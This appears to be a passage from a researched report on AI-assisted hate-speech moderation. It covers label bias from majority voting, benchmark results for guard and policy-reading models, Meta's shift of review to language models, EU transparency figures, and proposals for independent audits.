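Merging raters' votes by majority does the most damage when few people recognise an insult. Suppose a fifth of raters are Danish and only they find pigeon memes hateful. If the platform randomly assigns five raters to each meme, Danish raters will be the majority for only about 6% of the memes. The classifier is therefore trained on data that labels about 94% of them harmless, even though 20% of the individual votes were "hateful". Assigning more raters to each meme makes this worse. With 15, the share of memes labelled hateful falls to about 0.4%.

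### How a reviewer's mistake can return

Meta says its classifiers learn "from thousands of human decisions" and mainly assess posts that users report. The Oversight Board adds that the training data consists of reported and labelled examples, some with emojis. These statements suggest how a classifier could repeat a moderator's mistake, although neither document describes an actual case.

Suppose someone reports a pigeon emoji posted as an insult under a Danish family's photograph. The reviewer doesn't recognize the insult and leaves the comment up, and it enters the training data as a harmless example. One wrong label among thousands changes very little. But if most reviewers miss the same insult, most examples of it will be labeled harmless, and the retrained classifier will give the next one a low score. That comment is then less likely to reach a reviewer who knows what it means.

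Careless mistakes are less dangerous than mistakes that come from a shared gap in knowledge. They partly cancel out, because a reviewer who overlooks a caption one day may read a similar one the next. Reviewers who share a gap in knowledge tend to make the same mistake, so collecting more labels from them makes the classifier more confident but no more accurate.

Meta could correct the stored label whenever a specialist overturns a reviewer. That would fix the labels on appealed posts, but not on similar posts that nobody appealed. An audit of the training data would have to sample posts labelled harmless as well as posts labelled as violations, since the insults that reviewers missed are labelled harmless.

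### What a definition leaves out

Herrmann and colleagues used their 2,030 relabelled memes to find out what Facebook's original "hateful" label measured. The original label matched their label for intolerance on 89% of the memes. The original annotators marked more than 90% of the racist, sexist and religiously intolerant memes as hateful, but only 35% of the 63 politically intolerant ones, such as memes that call for the elimination of political opponents.

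The definition behind Facebook's labels lists traits such as race and religion but not political opinion, so a model could reproduce those labels perfectly and still fail to flag a meme about getting rid of everyone who votes for a particular party. A platform might want that, but it should know that it is making this choice when it picks the dataset.

The researchers then trained two small open models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, and compared their errors on the two kinds of label. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without extra training.

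| Model | Task | Harmful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | Hateful | 75% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Intolerant | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hateful | 58% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Intolerant | 36% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Hateful | 17% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | Intolerant | 16% | 21% |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the finer labels make models less prone to underenforcement. The table alone can't establish this, because the hateful and intolerant rows use different reference labels. A model might miss fewer intolerant memes simply because they are easier to recognise.

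Scoring every version against the original hateful label is fairer. On that test, training with only the new labels left LLaVA's accuracy at 73% and lowered Qwen's from 77% to 75%. Training with both sets raised LLaVA's to 76% and Qwen's to 82%, so the benefit seems to come from combining the labels. Qwen's error rates in the table also imply about 81% accuracy on intolerance, which matches the version trained on both sets rather than the 76% reported for the version trained on the new labels alone.

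GPT-5.1 made the opposite error, flagging about a fifth of the harmless memes. Nobody had trained it on these labels for the experiment, so its threshold for what counts as hateful came from OpenAI's earlier training and the wording of the prompt.

### Slurs whose speaker is unknown

Raters often can't tell who wrote a post, and this matters most for slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied three such slurs, one each for Black people, gay people and women. For each slur, six to nine members of the targeted group judged whether a moderation model should report each of 100 posts as hate speech, first imagining that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not.

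The researchers compared the share of annotators who would report each post with the post's score from Perspective, a tool that rates text for toxicity and, here, for attacks on identity. Perspective receives only the text, so a post gets the same score whoever its author is. The table shows the average gap between that score and the annotators' share, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Slur for | If the author belongs to the group | If the author is an outsider |
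|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Gay people | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Women | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For the slur against Black people, Perspective's scores matched annotators' judgments of posts by outsiders far better than their judgments of posts by Black people. It never scored a post containing the word below 0.40, even when the post paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. A Black user joking with friends would therefore get roughly the score appropriate for an outsider. The people who rated Perspective's training data may not have known who was speaking, but the study did not examine that data. The comparison also makes the strong assumption that Perspective's score is the probability that people would report a post.

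Some errors involved posts that had nothing to do with identity. Perspective gave a high toxicity score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once because the British slang for a cigarette is also a slur.

Choosing raters from the community would help with such posts, but it would not produce a single correct answer. When the annotators imagined an author from their own group, their agreement on whether to report a post was only 0.17 to 0.20 (alpha). When they imagined an outsider, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.25, although alpha can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Two annotators disagreed about a post that mentioned a "lemonade moment" because one took the phrase as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

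The researchers recruited a small sample through networks for people who work on AI, so other members of these communities may see the posts differently. Even so, a platform can't assume that one Black or gay rater shares the views of others in their community.

### Why the surrounding post did not help

*Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* found that giving models the whole post, to supply missing context, lowered their accuracy more often than it raised it. Eight models judged each meme in the paper's dataset, M3, with and without the accompanying text. M3 contains 2,455 memes from X, Weibo and 4chan's /pol/ board. With the text, five models became less accurate at separating hateful from normal memes, and two became more accurate. The remaining model called every meme hateful either way.

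The changes ranged from a loss of seven percentage points for a version of LLaVA to a gain of more than six for Google's Gemini 3. The models also had to name the category of hate, such as race or religion, and on that task macro F1 fell by about four to eight points for all six newer models.

The drop on categories may come from how the researchers made the labels. Three vision-language models proposed labels, and people settled disagreements between the models and voted on the results. For the hateful-or-normal label, the researchers included the post in the prompt, but for the category they told the models to go by the content of the image. Suppose a picture of a mosque accompanies a post about an election. A labelling model that looked only at the picture would choose "religion", so a tested model that read the post and chose "politics" would be marked wrong.

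This can't explain the lower accuracy in classifying memes as hateful or normal, because the labelling models had the post for that task. Including the post's text raised recall and lowered precision for four of the tested models. GPT-4o's recall rose from 80% to 89%, while its precision fell from 94% to 84%. More than half of the memes came from /pol/, where the text around a harmless picture is often hostile, so the models may have been reacting to the post even though the reference label was about the meme.

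The researchers also discarded memes that remained ambiguous after review. Context probably matters most for those memes, so M3 may understate the value of context. The study is good evidence that models don't reliably benefit from extra text, but weak evidence that a platform should withhold it.

M3 also shows that models can inherit labels from other models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B helped label the memes and was also one of the eight models tested. Without the post, it had the highest accuracy, at 90%, compared with 67% for Gemini 3. Part of that gap could reflect how closely each model's tendencies match those of the labelling models.

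### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A label records the raters' verdict but not their reasons, so a model can match it in a different way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked four older vision-language models to judge 500 of Facebook's memes and give a short justification.

Accuracy scores count a correct label as a success even when the model's reason for it is wrong. GPT-4o mini correctly labeled a racist meme about Black children as hateful, but its justification cited a neutral phrase from the meme's format as the problem and left out the caption's reference to a shooting range, which was the hateful part. LLaVA correctly flagged a misogynistic meme, but its explanation relied on a sentence that was not in the meme.

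The same tendencies can cause mistakes on other memes. LLaVA and Claude 3 Haiku both flagged a harmless meme, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish". All the models missed a cruel joke about a child with cancer because they interpreted the caption literally.

Chowdhury and colleagues give examples but not a rate, so their study can't show how often correct verdicts have bad reasons. The model was also prompted to give its verdict before its justification, so it may have made up the reason afterwards. Even a sensible explanation would then not prove that it had judged the meme sensibly.

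Benign confounders are a better test because they don't rely on the model's explanation. Researchers could replace the reference to a shooting range with something harmless and keep the rest of the meme. If the model still classifies the meme as hateful, it was probably reacting to the format or the children's appearance.

### Fixed categories and written policies

Platforms can try to avoid relying on old labels by giving a model their rules, but whether this works depends on how the model was trained. Developers train guard models specifically to detect unsafe content, usually in users' requests to chatbots and the replies. One such model, Meta's Llama Guard 4, learned a fixed set of harm categories in training, and it may keep judging by those even when an operator puts different ones in its prompt.

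General-purpose models such as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 can act as policy-reading models. If a platform using one decides to protect tourists, it can add a word to the policy instead of collecting thousands of new labels. Shieldstral, released in 2026, combines the two designs. It is a small guard model trained to detect unsafe content under whatever policy the operator supplies.

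Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared these designs in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* Their test, ModerationBench, has 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, divided into four equal sets.

| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Unsafe according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from March to December 2025 | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled | 83.7% |
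| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that closely resembled the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts from verified organisations | 0% |

Llama Guard did badly on the random posts, with an F1 of 0.14 using its own categories and 0.24 using Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, the researchers' general-purpose baseline, reached 0.44 with the same policy. Llama Guard also flagged 15% of the safe posts when using its own categories, but only 4.5% when using Bluesky's policy. The prompt therefore changed its behaviour, but not enough to match Llama 4 Scout.

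Shieldstral found 96% of the unsafe posts among the random posts, but it flagged 34% of all the random posts, and only 7% of those it flagged were unsafe. Its F1 score was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for a general-purpose Mistral model. Size could account for part of the gap, because the Mistral model has 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Shieldstral has 3 billion.

### Instructions against examples

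The researchers also compared two ways of conveying a policy to a model. In one, they gave it written instructions containing short definitions of the labels, the principles behind them, detailed rules, or all three. With only the definitions, models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. When a rule is vague, a model evidently applies its own default standard of what is unsafe.

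The other way was to show the model Bluesky's earlier decisions and short definitions of the labels, but not the full policy. The table gives F1 scores for the full instructions and for the type of example that worked best.

| Model and guidance | Random | Moderated | Near-moderated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, instructions | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5, examples | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
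| Gemma 4, instructions | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4, examples | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6, instructions | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.6, examples | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Bluesky's own system | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0 |

Bluesky scores zero in the last column because the researchers picked posts that Bluesky had not labelled. The random posts are the fairest comparison, but only about 25 of them were unsafe. The recall figures mean that Gemini found about 16 of these and Bluesky's system found three. Gemini's advantage over Bluesky is large enough to take seriously, but its advantage over Gemma is about nine fewer false alarms.

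Models did best when researchers gave them typical examples of each violation, and worst when the examples were the ones most similar to the new post. Across ten models, the share of harmless random posts they flagged rose from 13.6% with typical examples to 28.7% with similar ones. Many of the extra mistakes were posts wrongly labelled "rude".

This may be because all the harmless examples came from organisations' accounts. If someone swears about a late train, the closest "rude" examples will be other people swearing, while the closest harmless ones may be announcements from a university or a news outlet, so the post looks much more like the violations. Mei and colleagues' look-up system, which did benefit from similar examples, could draw on harmless memes about the same subject.

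Examples also pass moderators' past judgments on to the model, which written rules are supposed to avoid. The human annotators considered about 16% of the moderated posts safe, so they would reject roughly one in six examples drawn at random from Bluesky's decisions. Using examples also slowed Gemma from about 49 posts a minute with the full policy to ten, and made Gemini almost three times as expensive.

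### What the human score of 0.813 means

Two of the researchers labelled every post in ModerationBench, and a third settled the disagreements that remained. Their kappa was 0.813, which suggests reliable reference labels. But this figure covers all four sets together, and most of the organisations' posts were easy to tell from the moderated ones.

The two annotators at first disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than ended up labeled unsafe. If each had flagged about 2.7% of the posts, kappa would be only about 0.4, and one annotator's first verdicts would have an F1 of about 0.43 when scored against the other's. The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.4 for the moderated posts and 0.7 for the near-moderated ones. These are estimates, but they suggest that Gemini's 0.60 may be closer to human performance than it appears.

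None of these scores measures hate separately. Six of the nine Bluesky labels in the test concern sexual content, nudity, gore or self-harm. Hate mostly falls under "intolerance", one of three labels that Bluesky's human moderators assign. The annotators also judged posts without the conversation around them, and they counted a post as unsafe only if the text or an image broke a rule on its own. On a strict reading, the pigeon meme would be safe, because neither the photograph nor the sentence is hateful by itself. ModerationBench is therefore a poor test of multimodal hate, though it is a good test of how well a model applies a general policy.

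### A comparison with professional reviewers

The annotators in ModerationBench were researchers. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) work at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, they compared models with Zefr's professional moderators on 1,500 videos about drugs and alcohol, death and war, or children's content.

The human reviewers had an F1 of 0.98, and the best models, two versions of Gemini 2.0, had 0.91. Reviewing all the videos cost $974 with people and $28 with the cheaper of those two models. The models made some odd mistakes. For example, all of them classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content.

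The human advantage partly depends on who set the reference labels. The reviewers labelled the videos, and a senior colleague checked a sample of their work. If a reviewer made a mistake that the colleague missed, the reviewer would be scored as correct and any model that got the video right would be scored as wrong. If the colleague could see the reviewer's verdict, the two may also have agreed more often than independent reviewers would, as in the Dutch police experiment. The check did catch some mistakes, including one where a reviewer marked a video about the fictional serial killer Dexter as free of death and injury. Every model classified that video correctly.

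Scores of 0.91 and 0.60 do not mean that the older Gemini was better at moderation, because about 55% of Zefr's videos were risky, compared with 2.7% of Bluesky's random posts. If Gemini 2.0 Flash and the human reviewers kept the same error rates on material where 2.7% was risky, Gemini's precision would fall from 84% to about 11%, and the reviewers' precision would fall from 98% to about 53%.

The researchers also chose questions that suit a checklist. They turned each policy into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video features alcohol, and flagged the video if any answer was yes. A question such as whether people look down on pigeons is much harder to answer.

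### Whether newer models escape old labels

More capable models still disagree with older reference labels. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 354 memes from HarMeme, a dataset of harmful memes about COVID-19. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 79% of the labels, GPT-5.5 69%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 68% and Kimi K2.6 62%.

Some of these disagreements must be mistakes by the models. Others may occur because the original annotators used a broader or narrower definition of "harmful" than the models. Accuracy alone can't separate the two, so researchers would need new reviewers to judge the disputed memes without knowing which verdict came from the model.

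Giving a model the policy frees it from an old definition, but the rest of what it inherits comes from other sources, including the policy text and whoever wrote it. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so Majumdar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet draft detailed rules from the documentation of Bluesky's image classifier. For intolerance, they had only a one-sentence definition and a short note about culture, intent and political criticism. Similarly, a model given Meta's public policy would lack the internal list of emojis.

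A model has to fill the gaps in a policy with what it learned in pretraining, from vast amounts of text and images. For example, neither a one-sentence definition nor Meta's longer rule says whether people look down on pigeons. The model's answer may reflect the people who wrote most of its training data, and Bui and colleagues found that models from 2024 usually agreed most with American raters. The answer may also be out of date, although *Hatevolution* could not establish how much that matters.

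Two models can apply the same policy differently. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 usually gave the same label, but when they disagreed, they also tended to cite different rules. For one crude insult about Christ, Gemma cited "intolerance" and Qwen cited "rude". The written policy did not settle these cases for people either. Two of the researchers reviewed such disagreements to decide which model had made the better decision, and their agreement with each other was low (kappa 0.27).

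Human labels can still affect which policy-reading model a platform chooses. A platform that tests these models against its reviewers' past verdicts will prefer the one that best reproduces those verdicts, even if another model follows the policy more closely.

It is still better for a model to take its rules from a written policy than from a million stored votes, because people can read a policy and argue about it. But a platform should check that the model is using the text. It could remove nationality from the list of protected characteristics in a test copy of the policy, then resubmit the pigeon meme about Danes along with a version about a religious group. The model should now clear the first and still flag the second. If it flags both, its decision on the meme about Danes probably comes from pretraining. Majumdar and colleagues leave open how policy changes affect models' decisions,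 so nobody yet knows how often the models they tested would pass this check.

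## What is known about AI moderation on live platforms

Meta uses language models to decide on posts that users report, so the models' mistakes affect real people. Outsiders know less about these systems than about the ones researchers test in public, because they have to rely on Meta's statements, employees' accounts in newspapers, and figures that European law requires platforms to publish.

### How Meta moved reviews to language models

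In January 2025, Meta stopped removing most hateful conduct based on automated detection alone. Early that year, Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The drop doesn't show whether moderation decisions became more accurate, because Meta had also just narrowed its rules.

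Meta then added language models as a second opinion, mostly on posts that other systems had flagged for removal. Used this way, a model can prevent harmless posts from being deleted, but it can't catch hateful posts that the first system cleared. Meta wrote that it was beginning to see language models outperform people "for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

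In March 2026 Meta promised to deploy newer AI systems across its apps once they consistently did better than its current methods. Meta said the new systems worked in the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and could adapt to code words, slang and new emoji meanings. The early results it gave were about scams, impersonation, hacked accounts, fake websites and sexual solicitation, not hate speech. Meta also planned to rely less on outside moderators, such as those it paid through Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

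The models then took over about half of the review requests that used to go to people. Meta wanted them to handle 90% of requests for certain types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online, citing the *Financial Times*. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, in The Decoder, cites the same newspaper but says the models took over the first half in 2025. That is probably too early, because Meta wrote in March 2026 that it was only beginning to deploy the newer systems. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) gave the 50% figure in June, citing Axios. The 90% in that headline refers to staff, not review requests. A platform could give a model 90% of its nudity reviews and still need most of its reviewers for other posts.

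Meta also changed models during the rollout. According to The Decoder, it recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, for moderation. Good results with one model would be weak evidence that the other works well.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta said in a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré that in its latest tests, the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Both figures are relative, so if people got 10% of decisions wrong, the models would get 8.7% wrong. If people found 60 of every 100 violations, the models would find 66 and miss 34.

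The two improvements are more convincing together than either is alone, because a platform can usually improve on one measure by doing worse on the other.

Still, the error rates differ by only 1.3 percentage points, or 13 decisions in 1,000, and people can easily disagree about more posts than that. The two annotators who labelled ModerationBench, a test built from Bluesky posts, at first disagreed about 31 of 1,000 random posts. Errors in the reference labels matter most when the model makes the same ones, because its mistakes are then scored as correct.

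Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference labels are wrong because most labellers didn't know that a pigeon was an insult. A model trained on decisions by similar people repeats 40 of those errors. The reviewers it is compared with repeat only 20, because some of them know the insult.

| | Reviewers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference labels matched | 900 | 913 |
| Wrong labels among them | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 30 | 10 |
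| Posts judged correctly | 910 | 883 |

The model appears to make 13% fewer mistakes, but it is actually wrong about 117 posts and the reviewers about 90.

A model can also make fewer mistakes than people overall while making more on one kind of post. Suppose people get 10% of decisions wrong on every subject, and hateful conduct accounts for 5% of decisions. A model that gets 22% wrong on hateful conduct and 8% wrong on everything else gets 8.7% wrong overall. Meta could truthfully report 13% fewer mistakes even though the model made more than twice as many on hateful conduct. Meta's results seem to vary by subject. In March it said its systems had cut the rate of mistakes on sexual solicitation by more than 60%, so if the tests are comparable, the reduction on some other subjects must be below 13%.

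Meta has not published how many posts it tested, which languages they were in, what share were memes, or a separate result for hateful conduct. It also has not said who set the reference labels, or whether the people in the comparison were contractors working through a queue or policy specialists, who would be harder to beat.

Meta's regular statistics only partly fill this gap. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June. In the third quarter of 2025, the figures were just over 90% and 87%, according to Social Media Today. The rise is consistent with Meta's claim that mistakes are becoming rarer, but Meta also made changes other than to its models in that time.

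These figures are of very little use for judging how well Meta moderates hate, because it removes far more spam. In early 2025 Facebook removed 366 million pieces of spam, over 100 times the number of pieces it acted on for hateful conduct. If every removal counts equally, a fall in precision on hateful conduct from 90% to 50% would lower overall precision by less than half a percentage point. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) acknowledges this problem and says the company measures precision separately for each kind of violation, if it has enough samples. Meta could therefore probably publish a figure for hateful conduct now.

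### What employees say

Meta employees gave the *Guardian* a much more negative account in November 2026, which Harrison Dupré summarises. They said the models often wrongly removed posts and had trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Some of the remaining teams had half or two thirds of their former staff. One employee repeatedly tried to contact teams that Meta turned out to have disbanded.

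According to heise online, insiders had made similar complaints to the *Financial Times*, saying Meta was moving too fast and lacked good enough measures of the models' performance; Meta denies this.

Meta told the *Guardian* that it applied the same rules to everybody and that people could appeal decisions they thought were wrong. But the employees had said that users now found it harder to get mistakes fixed, even if they knew somebody at the company.

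Employees see individual failures but may not know how common they are, and some have reason to fear for their jobs. Meta has an interest too, since the *Financial Times* reports that the change should save it billions of dollars a year, although Meta disputes that cost is the reason. Both accounts could be true, because a model could make fewer mistakes than people on average and still do worse on Portuguese jokes about football. Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing error rates for each language and policy.

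### Error rates in European reports

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish accuracy indicators for their automated moderation, broken down by language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, the first that had to follow a common format. The platforms calculated the accuracy figures themselves.

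| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube and TikTok seem to have measured different things, which may explain why YouTube's software appears to miss almost every violation while TikTok's appears to catch nearly all of them. The share of tested posts that were violations, calculated from accuracy, precision and recall, is about 1% for YouTube and 96% for TikTok. YouTube probably counted violations among posts in general, while TikTok counted them mostly among posts that somebody had already found.

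TikTok gives its recall as 93.8%. Social Media Today reports the same figure as the share of violating content that TikTok's automated systems acted on without human review. If that description is right, the figure covers only known violations. It leaves out any that neither software nor people recognised, such as a pigeon emoji used as an insult.

TikTok's reported accuracy also fell from 99.2% in the first half of 2025 to 91.8% in the second half (TikTok, 2025). New EU reporting rules took effect in July, so the drop may only reflect a change in how TikTok calculates accuracy.

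Snapchat reports 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, but these figures can't all describe the same set of posts. A system with that precision and recall would be at least 90% accurate on any sample. Snapchat may have averaged results from different countries.

None of these figures covers human reviewers, so they can't confirm that models make fewer mistakes than people. They also combine hate with every other kind of violation. The language breakdown could have helped assess the employees' complaint about nuance, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and a figure for Belgium doesn't show whether a system is more accurate in Dutch than in French.

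Platforms must also send the EU a statement of reasons each time they restrict a post or account. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million of these statements for the same six months. The statements don't include the posts, so researchers can't judge the decisions again. They also can't reliably tell whether a person or a machine made each decision. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their statements as fully automated. X marked almost all of its statements as involving no automation, even though it supposedly handled nearly every case on the day the user posted.

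### Cases that independent reviewers judged again

Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that lets people in the EU dispute the decisions of six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Its experts check whether a decision followed the platform's own rules, and they can see the post itself if the platform hands it over.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre's experts reviewed 1,433 posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and they disagreed with the platform's decision in about 70% of cases. They also reviewed 77 posts that platforms had removed as hate speech and disagreed in about 45% of cases.

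These figures cover only decisions that someone disputed because they thought the platform was wrong, so they aren't error rates for ordinary decisions. The report also doesn't separate decisions by AI systems from decisions by people. Still, experts rejected 1,006 decisions to leave up reported hate speech, so the platforms are clearly missing a lot of it.

Platforms can limit this kind of check by not cooperating. The Appeals Centre ruled for the user by default in 72% of all its decisions because the platform had not supplied the content. Its rulings take 65 days on average, by which time most people have stopped looking at a meme. The rulings also don't bind the platforms, and according to RTÉ, the centre knew of only a "handful of cases" in which platforms had carried out its decisions on harmful content.

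### Users, an AI system and moderators on the same comments

Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared an AI system's decisions with those of professional moderators on real comments from the news site AOL. OpenWeb, the company that runs the comment sections, supplied both sets of decisions and surveyed its registered users. The 863 participants each saw the same ten comments, two for each of five categories: violence, doxxing (publishing private information), hate speech, sexual explicitness and personal attacks. They made 8,588 decisions in total about whether a comment should stay on the site.

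| | Share of comments published | Agreement with users | Kappa with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 66% | – | – |
| AI system | 70% | 65% | 0.19 |
| Professional moderators | 50% | 54% | 0.09 |

Users agreed with the AI system ten percentage points more often than with the professionals, mainly because users and the AI system both let more comments through than the professionals did. If each had published the same share of comments but chosen them at random, users would have agreed with the AI system 56% of the time and with the professionals 50% of the time, which accounts for about six of the ten points.

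The AI system and the professionals made the same choice on six of the ten comments, for a kappa of only 0.2. They disagreed on both hate speech comments. The AI system published one that a moderator blocked and held back one that a moderator approved, so making the system stricter or more lenient couldn't have fixed both disagreements. Users were also divided, with 58% wanting to publish the first comment and 50.3% the second.

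These results come from very few comments. Although 523 users agreed more often with the AI system and 118 with the professionals, replacing one comment could change a user's agreement rate by ten percentage points. Only one professional judged each comment, and a colleague might have decided differently.

The AI system also didn't make final decisions. It either published a comment and sent it to a moderator to check, or held it until a moderator approved it. It may reasonably publish a doubtful comment if a person will soon look at it. Barnoy accordingly does not treat any of the three groups as correct. The system combined several signals, including Google's Perspective, so the results provide little evidence about newer language models.

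Users saw only the text, without the article, the thread or the commenter's name. Even so, they cited missing context for just 1.5% of their decisions to publish. They mostly chose from a list of reasons, which may have discouraged that answer, but people may also not notice what they haven't been shown. For 35% of the decisions to publish, users said the comment was toxic but not enough to remove. An auditor should therefore ask separately whether a disputed post attacks anyone and whether the platform should remove it.

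### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board can examine more of Meta's system than other outsiders can. On 1 October 2026, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it announced new research on moderation with language models. The research will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's deployment and produce guidance for the whole industry.

In March the Board had welcomed some likely benefits, such as better explanations for users and less distressing work for reviewers. It also warned that language models were prone to bias and to making up facts, and that they handled sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly. It called for independent oversight while Meta made the change, and for enough data to judge the models' performance. The October announcement includes questions for the public about how platforms should test and audit the models, when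 models should pass a case to a person, and how well they handle memes, video and less common languages.

Confidential access should let the Board ask for the results that Meta hasn't published. But readers can check the Board's conclusions only if it can publish the figures behind them.

One reply, CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), suggests what a test should include. It describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "- 6 million" and a juice box emoji, a code for Jews. A model given only the text would receive only a number and a drink emoji. CyberWell also asks whether models can recognise violations in usernames, comments and audio, and whether platforms will apply the rules equally to accounts with large followings.

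### Testing models against independent panels

The most direct test would be to give a random sample of live decisions to a panel of outside experts who can't see the original verdicts. A panel that includes people who know the communities concerned can catch mistakes that a platform's reviewers and models share, which Meta's internal audits are less likely to find.

A panel would need to check about 8,000 decisions by people and 8,000 by models to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 8.7%. If three experts each spent a minute on every decision, that would take about 800 hours for one language. Covering all 24 official EU languages would take roughly 11 people working full time for a year. That is a modest cost for a company whose partners employed more than 15,000 reviewers in 2022. Finding suitable experts in every language would be a bigger obstacle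 than the cost.

The sample also has to include posts that are still up. If 1% of posts are hateful, 8,000 random posts contain only about 80 violations, and an estimated recall of 50% could be off by 11 percentage points either way. The panel could include extra reported posts and posts about often attacked groups, then adjust the results so that these posts don't count too heavily.

The European Commission already uses outside experts in a narrower test, in which organisations that specialise in illegal hate speech report posts to the platforms and monitor the response. The test can catch hate that platforms fail to remove after a report, but not wrongful removals, because the organisations only submit posts they consider illegal.

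Panel members should record their verdicts before discussing them, partly because people tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen. The platform should keep those first verdicts after the panel settles on an answer, which takes almost no extra work. If three experts split two to one on a meme, a model that gives the minority verdict hasn't made the same kind of mistake as one that misses an insult all three recognised.

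Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label samples of removed posts, that a second person may also review a sample, and that a third decides if the two disagree. Meta could therefore already publish a similar figure, the share of double-checked posts that needed a third reviewer. That share would show how much weight to give a difference of 1.3 percentage points.

Over time, a model can also stop recognising what people mean. To catch this, a platform needs test posts with dates and the version of the policy that applied. Each quarter, experts could label a few hundred new posts, including memes and emojis with their surrounding threads, and the platform could run the model on both the old and new sets. Each set should contain the same share of hateful posts. The platform would have to pay for new labels every quarter and keep some posts secret, since developers could train on a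 public set and people could study it to avoid detection.

### Routing, alarms and appeals

Some failures happen before anyone judges a post, such as the language faults that affected both monkey emoji posts. A platform can catch these failures by recording the language and region it assigned to each post and having local speakers check a sample. Region can matter because a Portuguese-speaking reviewer in Lisbon may not know what a phrase means in Rio. The main cost is keeping reviewers available for languages that produce few cases. Meta would still need them if it kept its promise to cover 98% of people online, because a model can process a language and still misclassify jokes in it.

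Platforms also have to decide when a model should pass a case to a person. They need to escalate some high-confidence decisions as well as low-confidence ones. Escalating only low-confidence decisions works for posts that the model scores as ambiguous, but a model that was not trained on the pigeon insult may label the emoji harmless with very high confidence.

Random checks alone would find few of these insults. Suppose a model clears 100,000 comments a month with high confidence, and 200 of them are hateful. People who check a random 1% will read 1,000 comments and find about two hateful ones. That sample helps to estimate how much the model misses, but user reports and community organisations are better for discovering a new code. Once users or an organisation have identified the code, the platform can send similar posts to specialists.

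Alarms for sudden spikes in removals need few resources and can catch a software fault that deletes harmless posts. In late 2025, such a fault at Meta more than doubled wrongful removals for a very short time. Faults like this can be hard to see in quarterly figures, because if wrongful removals double for three days, the quarter's total rises by only about 3%.

A spike in removals can also be a correct response to real abuse, such as racist emojis after a football match, so someone has to check a sample before switching anything off. An alarm based on successful appeals would help distinguish mistaken removals from correct ones. It would have flagged the Colombian police cartoon, because users who posted it won nearly all their appeals. No alarm for removals can detect when a new hateful code spreads and the model removes nothing.

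Appeals can catch individual mistakes that are too rare to set off an alarm, as long as the reviewer doesn't repeat the original reasoning. If a model removes a Danish user's joke about himself because it can't identify the speaker, the same model will probably reject his appeal. A person could read his explanation and look at his profile. Meta says people will keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts and in reports to the police, but it didn't promise the same for ordinary posts.

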